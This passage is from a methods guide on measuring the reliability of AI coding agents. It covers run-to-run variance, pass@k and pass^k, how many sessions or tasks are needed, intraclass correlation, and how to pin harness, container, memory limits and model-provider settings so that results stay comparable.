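*Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, reports standard deviations for eight agents over three passes. They range from 0.55 to 3.87 points, a sevenfold difference. But if all eight agents had the same true standard deviation, the largest estimate would still be at least seven times the smallest about a third of the time. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which also uses three repeats, warns that so few trials limit the precision of its standard deviations.

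A team that can run only three sessions per task can still get a decent estimate of the typical standard deviation across a set of tasks by averaging the variances of many tasks and taking the square root. Three sessions on each of 20 tasks give 40 degrees of freedom, as many as 41 sessions on one task. The estimate may be far off for any particular task.

### Other ways to describe the spread

The range, from the lowest score to the highest, is easy to understand but grows with the number of sessions. For normally distributed scores, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with 3 sessions, 3.1 with 10 and 4.1 with 30. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 sessions on SWE-bench Verified, and the scores from each configuration's ten passes had a range of between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. With three passes of the same agents, the ranges would have been just over half as wide on average.

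Quantiles are more useful to someone who worries about bad sessions. One session in 20 scores below the 5th percentile, and it takes 59 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

If sessions simply succeed or fail, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sessions succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. For a task with c successes in m sessions, the estimates are

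pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Suppose the agent reports the missing permission check in 6 of 10 code reviews. For k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. Cubing the observed 60% would give 22% for pass^3, but this shortcut is too high on average because it magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. Pass@3 is the relevant measure if someone will test every bug reported in three reviews, and pass^3 is the relevant one if three releases will each depend on a single review.

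Benchmarks average these estimates over their tasks. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times on planning problems such as freight routing and staff scheduling. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a computer, ran the model Astra five times on 50 tasks. The last row below is calculated from the *cua-speedrun* counts of fully solved tasks.

| Agent and tasks | k | One session | At least one of k | All k |
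|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard planning tasks (Li and colleagues) | 3 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |
| Astra, computer tasks (*cua-speedrun*) | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |

Astra either solves a task nearly every time or never does, so extra attempts add almost nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hard planning tasks at least once but solved only one of them three times.

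Two sessions with the same score may also have taken different actions. A simple way to compare them is to list each session's actions in order and count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. Suppose that in one code review the agent lists the files, opens the deletion code, runs the tests and reports. In another, it lists the files, opens the login page, opens the deletion code and reports. Two changes turn the first list into the second, and each list has four actions, so the distance is 2/4, or 0.5. Ten sessions give 45 such distances, but these still contain only ten sessions' worth of information.

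### The rule for comparing two agents

Suppose two agents each complete n sessions on the same task, and their scores have the same standard deviation, SD. The difference between their averages has a standard error of SD × √(2/n). A test at the 5% level detects a difference if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of that, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

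gap = 2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × SD²/gap² ≈ 16 × SD²/gap²

Detecting a gap of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 sessions per agent, and a gap half that size takes 64.

The rule also works for full passes over a benchmark. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points from Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain takes the nine passes per agent mentioned earlier, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 36 passes are 18,000 sessions for each agent.

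For a 10-point gain, the rule gives 0.36 passes, which rounds up to one, but only because it assumes the standard deviation is known from earlier passes. Bjarnason and colleagues similarly list two passes per agent for a 5-point gain. Two passes per agent have a 91% chance of detecting that gain if the standard deviation is known to be 1.5 points, but only about a 45% chance if the team has to estimate it from the same four passes.

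A borrowed standard deviation is an estimate, and the rule squares it, which magnifies any error. If the 1.5 points came from ten passes of one agent, the true value could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, and detecting a 2-point gain could require 5 to 30 passes. If the estimate came from three passes, the number required could be anywhere from 3 to more than 350.

### 584 sessions on one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show what these numbers mean for a team with a single task. They ran 584 sessions on the flight-delay program. The 312 and 156 sessions described earlier had 52 per pairing, and the other 116 came from a first study of six harnesses and six hosted models, with three per pairing.

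They scored each delivered program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score was the program's AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148. Scoring error was about 0.0005, and retraining the same program changed the score by about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents did.

Excluding sessions that broke the rules, the six pairings with 52 sessions had averages from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation within a pairing was larger, at 0.0107. A typical session from the best pairing was well within the range of sessions from the worst.

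Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then worked out what a team would conclude from three sessions of each pairing. For two harnesses on the same model, the one with the lower average over all its sessions came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. The normal distribution gives similar figures. The chance of picking the wrong agent is

Φ[−gap/(SD × √(2/n))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 0.0053, an SD of 0.011 and n = 3, this is about 28%. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

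| Comparison | Observed gap | Sessions needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Two harnesses on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Two harnesses on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The harness rows use the widest gap on each model, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked after seeing the data. They note that this makes the gaps look larger, so the number of sessions needed may be higher. The gap of 0.0039 is also uncertain, since even with about 50 sessions per harness its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.0078. This is another reason to follow Jarmak's advice and plan for the smallest gap that would change the decision.

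Testing whether an upgrade helps one harness more than another takes twice as many sessions per group as comparing two agents, about 32 × SD²/gap², because the effect is a difference between two differences and four averages contribute error. The switch to GLM-5.3 raised pi's average by 0.0152 and OpenCode's by 0.0055. Fifty-two sessions per group are enough to detect the 0.0097 difference between these gains, although the harnesses to compare were again chosen after the data were seen.

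### Why a few attempts still buy a better result

Three sessions are too few to rank two agents but enough to improve the program a team ends up with. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used their recorded sessions to calculate the exact results of running several sessions, rejecting any program that broke the rules, and keeping the remaining program with the best score on the evaluation data.

| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
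|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Three attempts raised the median by 0.0081, more than the gap between any two harnesses on the same model. Most of the benefit was protection against a bad session, since the 5th percentile rose much more than the 95th.

Choosing among three finished programs is easier than ranking the agents that wrote them. The finished programs are fixed, and the team can measure each one accurately on the evaluation data. To rank the agents, the team has to predict the average score of programs the agents have not yet written. Variation between sessions makes that prediction harder, but it also raises the expected score of the best of three programs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

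The policy depends on a check that separates good results from bad ones and stays relevant later. On flights from the following year, the benefit of three attempts fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022, and the agents' programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

### Splitting the variance between tasks and sessions

With several tasks, a team can spend its budget on more tasks or on more sessions per task. The formula that Milletarì and Kundu use for success rates also applies to scores. For T tasks with K sessions each, the variance of the average is

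between-task variance/T + within-task variance/(TK)

If the total number of sessions, TK, is fixed, only the first term depends on how the team divides them among tasks. That term is smallest when the team uses as many tasks as possible and runs one session on each.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give an example with 400 sessions in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within tasks. Spreading the sessions over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%.

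Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, measured the split for a small coding agent. The agent attempted 128 tasks four times each, then did so again in a second round with nothing changed. It succeeded in 103 of 512 sessions in the first round and 97 in the second. Over the eight sessions per task, it never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, so all the observed variation between sessions came from the other 35.

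This is why the totals varied so little between rounds. If every session had the same 19.5% chance of success, a round's score would have a standard deviation of 1.75 points, but Nguyen's estimate from the variation within tasks is 1.01 points. "Never" means only that the agent failed in all eight sessions, and an agent that solves a task 10% of the time would do that 43% of the time.

Nguyen's figures imply the following standard errors for different ways of spending a budget:

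| Tasks × sessions per task | Error for these tasks | Error for similar new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 128 × 4 | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 32 × 16 | 1.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 512 × 1 | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |

Running each of the 128 tasks four times instead of once halves the error for a claim about those tasks, but barely reduces it for a claim about new tasks. The last column is optimistic because it is calculated as if tasks were independent, but tasks from the same software project tend to succeed or fail together.

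One of Nguyen's comparisons shows the difference between the two claims. A modified version of the agent succeeded in 118 of 512 sessions, against 97 for the original in the same round. This 4.1-point gain is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from repeating the same tasks, so the two versions very probably differ on those tasks. But a test that treated the 19 software projects as the sample gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04. This was above the threshold of 0.025 that Nguyen had set in advance, so Nguyen recorded the improvement as not confirmed.

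Picking the best of many variants also tends to overstate its gain. Nguyen chose this version and two others because each had led an earlier trial on 48 different tasks. Their leads in those trials were 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points, but their gains on new tasks were −0.35, −0.39 and 4.1. Some shrinkage is expected because, even if five variants were all exactly as good as the original, the best of them would lead it by about 2.4 points on average in a trial of that size.

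### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) summarizes the split in one number:

ICC = between-task variance/(between-task variance + within-task variance)

An ICC of 1 means sessions on the same task always agree, so repeating a task adds no information. An ICC of 0 means all tasks have the same average and results differ only by chance. Nguyen's figures correspond to an ICC of about 0.66.

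In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found similar values when agents had to work out the hidden equations of simulated systems. With three sessions per system, the ICC on 80 systems was 0.66 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and 0.69 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a subset of 20, it was 0.45 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1. These two stronger models look less consistent partly because they solved about half of the systems, and yes-or-no results vary most at that success rate. DeepSeek and Gemini failed on most systems every time.

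Ji and colleagues calculate that, with about 80 sessions in total, running three on each of 27 systems would estimate a success rate with 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of running one on each of 80 systems. For the difference between two agents, the ratio is smaller, at 1.0 to 1.7. Both agents attempt the same systems, so a hard system lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran 64 sessions per question on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools. On its hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.304, while GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.629. Their recommendation to report the ICC next to accuracy is sensible, but it does not follow that an improvement in accuracy can be trusted only if the ICC rises too, as they also argue.

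An agent's ICC can fall when the agent improves. Suppose an agent always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the others. Its success rate is 50% and its ICC is 1. If an upgrade lets it also solve each of the other five half the time, its success rate rises to 75% but its ICC falls to 0.33. The ICC also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks has an ICC of 0, and adding ten impossible tasks raises it to 0.33 without any change in the agent.

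A second kind of ICC compares configurations on one task instead of tasks under one configuration. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to estimate how reliably the average of n sessions separates configurations:

reliability = n × ICC/[1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in the averages reflects real differences between configurations. For the six pairings that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran 52 times, the published averages and standard deviations imply an ICC of about 0.09. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would then take about 43 sessions per pairing.

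### When to add tasks and when to add sessions

Adding tasks is better than adding sessions per task when the claim is about how an agent performs on tasks in general. Adding sessions is better when the team has run out of suitable tasks or wants to know how the agent behaves on one particular task. For example, an engineer who wants to know how often the agent reports the missing permission check cannot learn that from reviews of other websites.

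If the claim concerns only the average over a fixed set of tasks, the between-task term disappears. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a set of 26 engineering design tasks, holds the tasks fixed and reports a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the average score of an agent that attempted each task three times. It computes the interval by repeatedly drawing from each task's scores. With only three scores per task, this method makes intervals about 18% too narrow.

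Only testing on other benchmarks can correct for a benchmark that happens to suit one model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a statistical model to results from nine benchmarks with 1,117 tasks. On the fitted model's scale, the tendency of particular AI models to do unusually well or badly on particular tasks had a standard deviation of 0.88, which falls to about 0.09 when averaged over 100 tasks. The same tendency at the level of whole benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.52, and adding tasks or sessions from the same benchmark does not reduce it.

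## Holding the runtime fixed

The runtime is the part of the configuration that the engineer controls most directly, but it is also easy to change by accident. Pinning it means fixing each of the following parts and recording its value:

| Part | What to record | How it can affect a code review |
|---|---|---|
| Harness version | Version number and a hash of the program | A new release may handle long files differently |
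| System prompt | A hash of the text the harness sends | An instruction to be brief may shorten the list of bugs |
| Default reasoning effort | The actual setting, not "default" | At lower effort, the model thinks less before it acts |
| Tool versions | Search programs, test runner, language server | A different search tool may return other files |
| Container image | Its digest | The image supplies the installed packages |
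| Operating system | Name, version and command shell | The agent writes different commands |
| Working path | The full folder name and user name | Both can appear in the prompt |
| Processor | Type and number of cores | Slow tests may hit a time limit |
| Memory | Guaranteed allocation and kill limit | A large test suite may crash the container |
| Time limits | Per command and per session | The agent may stop before it reaches the deletion code |
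| Network access | What the agent can reach | Packages and documentation may change |

A harness's settings can change results even when the harness stays the same. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first sent the model the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the model's context filled up, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The first solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72. Lewis deliberately limited the context to 20,480 tokens, so the gap would probably be narrower with a larger context.

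New releases of the agent software can also change the results. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with one fixed model on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant trend over time.

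They attribute these fluctuations to the harness rather than chance, but the data only partly justify this. The two attempts at a task disagreed 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each release's score. The scores of 35 identical releases would therefore typically span about 10 points. The observed span of 16 points makes real differences very likely, but two releases a few points apart may be equally good. Token use per session changed more clearly. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks (26%), but used 52% more tokens.

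### Labels and hashes

A version label is a name that somebody assigns, whereas a content hash is a long number computed from the contents, so changing one byte changes the hash. Containers start from packaged file systems called images. Docker's *Image digests* explains that a publisher can move a tag such as "python:3.13" to a new image, but a digest, which is a SHA-256 hash, always identifies the same image. A tag can also refer to two images on the same day, because Docker selects the one that suits the machine's processor.

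Two engineers using the same harness version can also have different tools. Anthropic's (2026) release notes for its coding agent, Claude Code, describe a change on 22 April that replaced two search tools with faster command-line programs. The change applied to native installations on macOS and Linux, but not to Windows or to copies installed through the package manager npm.

A hash of the program would distinguish those installations, but it does not cover settings the program downloads when it runs. Claude Code fetches feature flags, which let Anthropic turn functions on or off remotely. In November 2026, Anthropic added a way to stop fetching them, so that every flag keeps its built-in value. The most direct check is to save the requests the harness sends to the provider and hash the system prompt and tool definitions in them. Claude Code has been able to log these requests since April.

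Pinning an image by its hash doesn't fix the online resources an agent uses during a session. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, had pinned its images for version 2.0, but its maintainers found that something outside the image had changed in nine of the 89 tasks since they built the benchmark. An agent that downloads a package during a session gets whatever the server offers that day, unless the team provides a fixed local copy.

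### Memory limits and false failures

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured the effect of resource limits separately from the rest of the runtime. It reported Terminal-Bench 2.0 results under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory in advance and stops the container if its memory use reaches a separate kill limit. In the strictest setting, both were equal to the benchmark's recommended figure, which left no room for a brief peak. Suppose both are 2 GB, and a code review uses 1.5 GB except for one second, when the test suite needs 2.2 GB. The software stops the container and the session counts as a failure, even if the agent was about to report the missing permission check. With a kill limit of 6 GB, the session would have finished.

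| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the recommended figure | 5.8% | |
| Three times the figure | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. The success rate barely rose, because most of the sessions that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut the crash rate by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every session saved from a crash had succeeded, more than half of that gain would have come from sessions that would not have crashed under the limit.

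Anthropic attributes this gain to the methods that the extra memory makes possible. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need much less memory. A tight limit favours the second approach, while a generous one lets both work. The two settings therefore test somewhat different abilities, and a team should not pool sessions from both.

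Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed allocation and a kill limit for each task, set so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the guaranteed allocation achieved this. The difference in scores had a p-value of 0.40, but that does not prove the limit has no effect, and Anthropic puts the spread across moderate settings at just under 2 points. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

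The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten sessions each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Chance could explain this difference, since its standard error is about 1 point if results vary as much as they typically do on SWE-bench Verified. But the score rose with each increase in memory, which makes a real effect more likely.

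Terminal-Bench has since changed its limits. Version 2.1, in May 2026, fixed eight tasks whose resource limits were too low for at least one valid approach. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits, and now gives every task eight hours. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by a reviewer of the benchmark, reports that some tasks had failed because the budget was too small for the work. Frontier models rarely reach the new limits, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. The benchmark therefore puts less weight on efficiency than it did before.

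Since version 4.0, teams can tell from the benchmark's version number which old results are still usable. If the first part changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the agent's task or environment has changed and everyone must run new sessions. If only the second part changes, the grading has changed, and a team can regrade its saved sessions. If only the third part changes, the update was something like a correction to the documentation, and old results remain valid. An engineer can sort any runtime change into the same three categories.

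### An update in the middle of a study

Native installations of Claude Code update themselves in the background, and Anthropic notes that an update takes effect the next time the program starts. If an engineer launches 20 code reviews one after another and an update arrives during the eighth, the last twelve run on the new version.

Suppose the agent reports the missing permission check in 5 of the first 8 sessions (63%) and, after the runtime version changes, in 1 of the last 12 (8%). The combined figure of 30% describes neither version well. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.018 for the difference.

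If the counts had been 3 of 8 and 3 of 12, the difference would not be significant, but that would be almost no evidence that the two versions behave alike. It takes about 40 sessions on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%. The engineer should report the two counts separately instead of pooling them, unless the change between versions could not have affected the agent.

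It is easier to prevent the split. Claude Code's installer accepts an exact version number, and the DISABLE_UPDATES setting blocks both automatic and manual updates. Another setting specifies a minimum version, but it only prevents downgrades. Anthropic also publishes a SHA-256 checksum for each program file, so a team can check that every machine has the same file.

### Seven weeks of Claude Code

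In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about worse answers to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, the default reasoning effort went from high to medium, because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April.
- On 26 March, an update introduced a bug in sessions left idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
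- On 16 April, a new system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

The three changes did not affect the API, the interface through which other programs call the model, so a team that used its own harness could ignore them. The provider might still have changed something else.

The problem was hard to spot because the changes reached different users at different times. Anthropic writes that it could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Weeks of testing had found no harm from the length limits, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If this means 3 percentage points, detecting it on a benchmark with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points would take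 about four full passes before the change and four after. An ordinary user who runs a few sessions a day has little chance of noticing such a drop.

If a team had repeated the same code review throughout this period with Opus 4.6 and the default settings, the sessions it could pool would depend on its subscription. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the return to high effort on 7 April for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who pay through an API key or a cloud provider, but not until 22 April for individual Pro and Max subscribers.

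| Dates in 2026 | Default effort, Team plan | Default effort, Max plan | Length limits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | High | No |
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium | Medium | No |
| 7 to 16 April | High | Medium | No |
| 16 to 20 April | High | Medium | Yes |
| 20 to 22 April | High | Medium | No |
| After 22 April | High | High | No |

If these three changes were the only ones, a Team customer could combine sessions from before 4 March, from 7 to 16 April and from after 20 April. A Max subscriber could combine sessions from 4 March to 16 April with those from 20 to 22 April. A team that had always set the effort to high itself could combine all sessions except those from the four days with length limits. All three would also need to exclude sessions resumed between 26 March and 10 April after a break of more than an hour.

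The 4 March change came in version 2.1.68 (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*), and the 20 April fixes came in version 2.1.116. Between those versions, Anthropic also changed how the file-reading tool numbers lines and how much old text the editing tool quotes. Either change alters the text that the model reads or writes. The strict approach is therefore to pool only sessions with the same version and effort, which might leave a team that ran one review a day with groups of one or two sessions.

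Sorting the sessions by date is also unreliable, because a machine that nobody restarted could still have been running with the length limits on 21 April. A team that recorded the version and effort level in each session could group its results correctly. Installing a single version on 4 March and blocking updates would have avoided the problem.

### Operating systems, paths and language servers

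Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes parts of the runtime that people rarely think to record. It reports what Microsoft's developers observed in their own tests but gives no counts, so it shows what to check but not how large the effects are.

The operating system and the harness had the widest effects in these tests. Agents use PowerShell on Windows and usually bash or zsh on macOS and Linux, and Microsoft finds that models use the Unix shells more fluently. In tests with four models, several chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows but Python or Node.js on Linux for the same request. Specifying the technology in the request usually overrode this preference.

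Names in the working path can also influence the agent. Microsoft wanted to know which cloud service agents would choose without guidance, but one test ran under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, Microsoft's own service, and the team couldn't tell whether it would have done so without that name in the path. In folders with names like "poc" (proof of concept), agents sometimes left out login checks and simplified error handling. A code reviewer might treat a missing permission check as unimportant in a folder called "demo". Microsoft recommends a neutral path such as /workspace/project.

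A language server is a program that checks code for errors while someone edits it. If one is running, the agent may correct a type error immediately. Without one, the agent may not notice the error until the build fails, and then it needs extra steps to fix it. Developers' machines often have a language server and test containers often do not, so the same agent may look less capable in a container.

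An engineer can measure such an effect by changing one part at a time, for example by running 40 reviews in a folder called "demo" and 40 in one called "project".

### Does a pinned runtime still resemble real use?

Most people who use a coding agent let it update and run it on a machine full of other software, so results from a frozen container may not predict their results well.

Anthropic's experience in April supports the objection. Two unrelated experiments, one internal, made the idle-session bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build. A carefully controlled test can miss a problem if it holds the wrong runtime fixed. Pinning can also preserve a fault. A team that froze the 16 April release would have kept measuring the effect of the length limits until it changed versions.

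The runtime still needs to be pinned, but this is a reason to choose it carefully. Microsoft advises matching the users' operating system and harness before smaller details. The engineer can install the public build, add the memory and language server that users have, and keep this setup unchanged while the sessions run. If users are split between Windows and macOS, each system needs its own set of sessions.

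Results from a pinned release go out of date. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five coding agents, so testing every release thoroughly is rarely practical. Someone who wants to know what users will experience over several months could run 20 sessions on each of five releases instead of 100 on one. This gives a less precise frequency for each release but shows whether the frequency changes between them. To find out whether a new instruction improves the agent, an engineer should instead compare the old and new instructions on the same release.

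### A manifest for each session

A manifest is a short file that records the configuration of a session. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, asks leaderboards to require the model, the harness version, a hash of the environment and the dataset version. Microsoft's list adds the operating system, tool versions and language server. For the code review, a manifest might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

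```
session:            review-014
started:            2026-12-01 09:40 UTC
harness:            example-agent 3.2.1
harness hash:       sha256:8c1f...
updates, flags:     both off
reasoning effort:   high
system prompt:      sha256:51da...
tool definitions:   sha256:e07b...
container image:    sha256:94b2...
system, shell:      Debian 12, bash
language server:    none
working path:       /workspace/project
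processor:          4 cores, x86-64
memory:             4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB kill limit
time limits:        10 min per command, 60 min per session
network:            local package copy only
provider, model:    as recorded from the replies
source tree:        recorded version of the repository
ended:              completed, peak memory 5.1 GB
```

A script should fill in these values from the running session, because a hand-written list records what the engineer intended to run, which may differ from what ran. The last line helps explain failures. This session used 5.1 GB at its peak, so it would have crashed with a 4 GB kill limit.

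Before counting findings, the engineer can group the sessions whose manifests match except for the session's name, start time and ending. If this gives groups of 8 and 12 sessions, comparing the two groups' manifests shows which part of the configuration changed.

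## Holding the model provider fixed

The manifest's line for the provider and model covers the part of the configuration that the engineer controls least. A harness requests a model by name, such as "kimi-k2-thinking", but the name identifies at most the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Several other things shape the reply:

| Layer | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Gateway | Which of several companies answers, if the engineer uses a service that forwards requests |
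| Route | Which interface carries the request, and which settings survive the trip |
| Host | Whose machines run the model, with what rate limits and outages |
| Serving software | How the host batches requests and handles settings such as reasoning effort |
| Numerical precision | How many bits store each weight (fewer bits are cheaper but less exact) |
| Chat template | How messages and tool definitions become the single text the model reads |
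| Token limits | How long a prompt or reply can be before the host cuts it off |
| Caching | Whether the host reuses calculations from an earlier prompt, which can slightly alter the rounding |

A gateway can send two requests from the same code review to different companies that host the model. OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, applies its default routing rule to every request. *How OpenRouter Model Routing Works* explains that the rule puts hosts with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds last, then picks among the cheapest of the others, weighted by the inverse square of price. A host that charges $1 per million tokens is therefore four times as likely to get a request as one that charges $2. If these are the only two hosts and the second lowers its price to $1, its share of requests rises from 20% to 50%, even though the engineer has changed nothing.

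An engineer can turn this off by giving OpenRouter an ordered list of hosts (OpenRouter's *Provider routing*), but by default OpenRouter still falls back on another host if the first is unavailable. The documentation for a client library, *openrouter-rs 0.5.2*, describes a setting that returns an error instead, which is better for a measurement than switching hosts silently. Nous Research's *Provider routing*, a guide to the Hermes harness, adds a setting that skips hosts that don't support every parameter in the request, since those hosts may silently ignore the temperature.

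The chat template can matter more than the choice of host. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer sent 4,000 test requests to Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's service returned 1,286 valid tool calls, but the developer's vLLM server returned only 218. The main cause was that vLLM dropped a template setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. After repairs to the template, the server returned 1,007 valid calls.

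Some of the remaining invalid calls were to tools not offered in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can generate. It also corrects malformed tool-call labels in the conversation history before the model reads them. Part of the model's apparent reliability therefore comes from the host's software.

### Aliases, snapshots and local weights

| What the engineer uses | What it pins | What can still change |
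|---|---|---|
| Moving alias, such as chat-latest | Only a product line | The weights and everything around them |
| Snapshot, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | The weights | Serving software, hardware, caching, and whether the model is still available |
| Locally held weights | The weights, template, serving software, precision and limits | Only what the engineer changes, apart from sampling and rounding |

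OpenAI's changelog lists four releases or updates of the snapshot behind chat-latest between 5 May and 6 August 2026. If an engineer ran a few code reviews a week with chat-latest during that period, their average would combine results from up to four models.

A model name without a date can refer to a fixed snapshot or be an alias, and only the provider's documentation shows which. Anthropic states that from the 4.6 generation onwards, a dateless name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to one fixed snapshot, and that it does not update the weights or configuration under an existing name. For earlier models, a short name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot.

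A provider can change its service while the model's weights stay the same. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights. If a code review spends nearly all its time waiting for the model, a session that used to take 70 minutes would now take 50 and finish within a 60-minute limit. On 13 March, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 reads images and kept the same model name. On 29 May, it began keeping cached prompts for 24 hours by default for many customers.

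Setting a seed only partly fixes a model's outputs. OpenAI offers a seed setting in one of its interfaces, but promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs (*Advanced usage*). Replies also carry a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters the model's configuration on its servers. This code is worth saving because a change in the middle of a study is a reason to split the sessions into two groups. Other providers offer less. Albrecht and colleagues report that they could not set seeds for Claude, so they recorded the exact model names and dates of use.

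Snapshots also expire. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027, and after that nobody outside the company will be able to repeat a session with it. Locally held weights don't expire, but their name alone doesn't identify them either. Moonshot fixed Kimi K2's template by editing files in the model's public repository, so two engineers who downloaded "Kimi K2" a month apart could have different templates. Engineers should record the repository's version along with the model's name.

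### The same model at different hosts

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The company ran a mathematics competition 32 times at each host with reasoning effort set to high. Median scores ranged from 36.7% at a host that sells compressed models to 93.3% at several others. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because its old version of vLLM ignored the effort setting and used medium for every request. Azure fixed this, and its score rose to 93.3% in the updated results five days later.

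Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, made a similar comparison in a post on why benchmarking is hard. It ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model, and the problems were worse for GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than for established models such as Qwen3. Epoch AI found several causes:

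- Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits.
- Some returned empty or cut-off replies, in certain cases because their real token limit was lower than the advertised one.
- A few replies took longer than the ten-minute time limit.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

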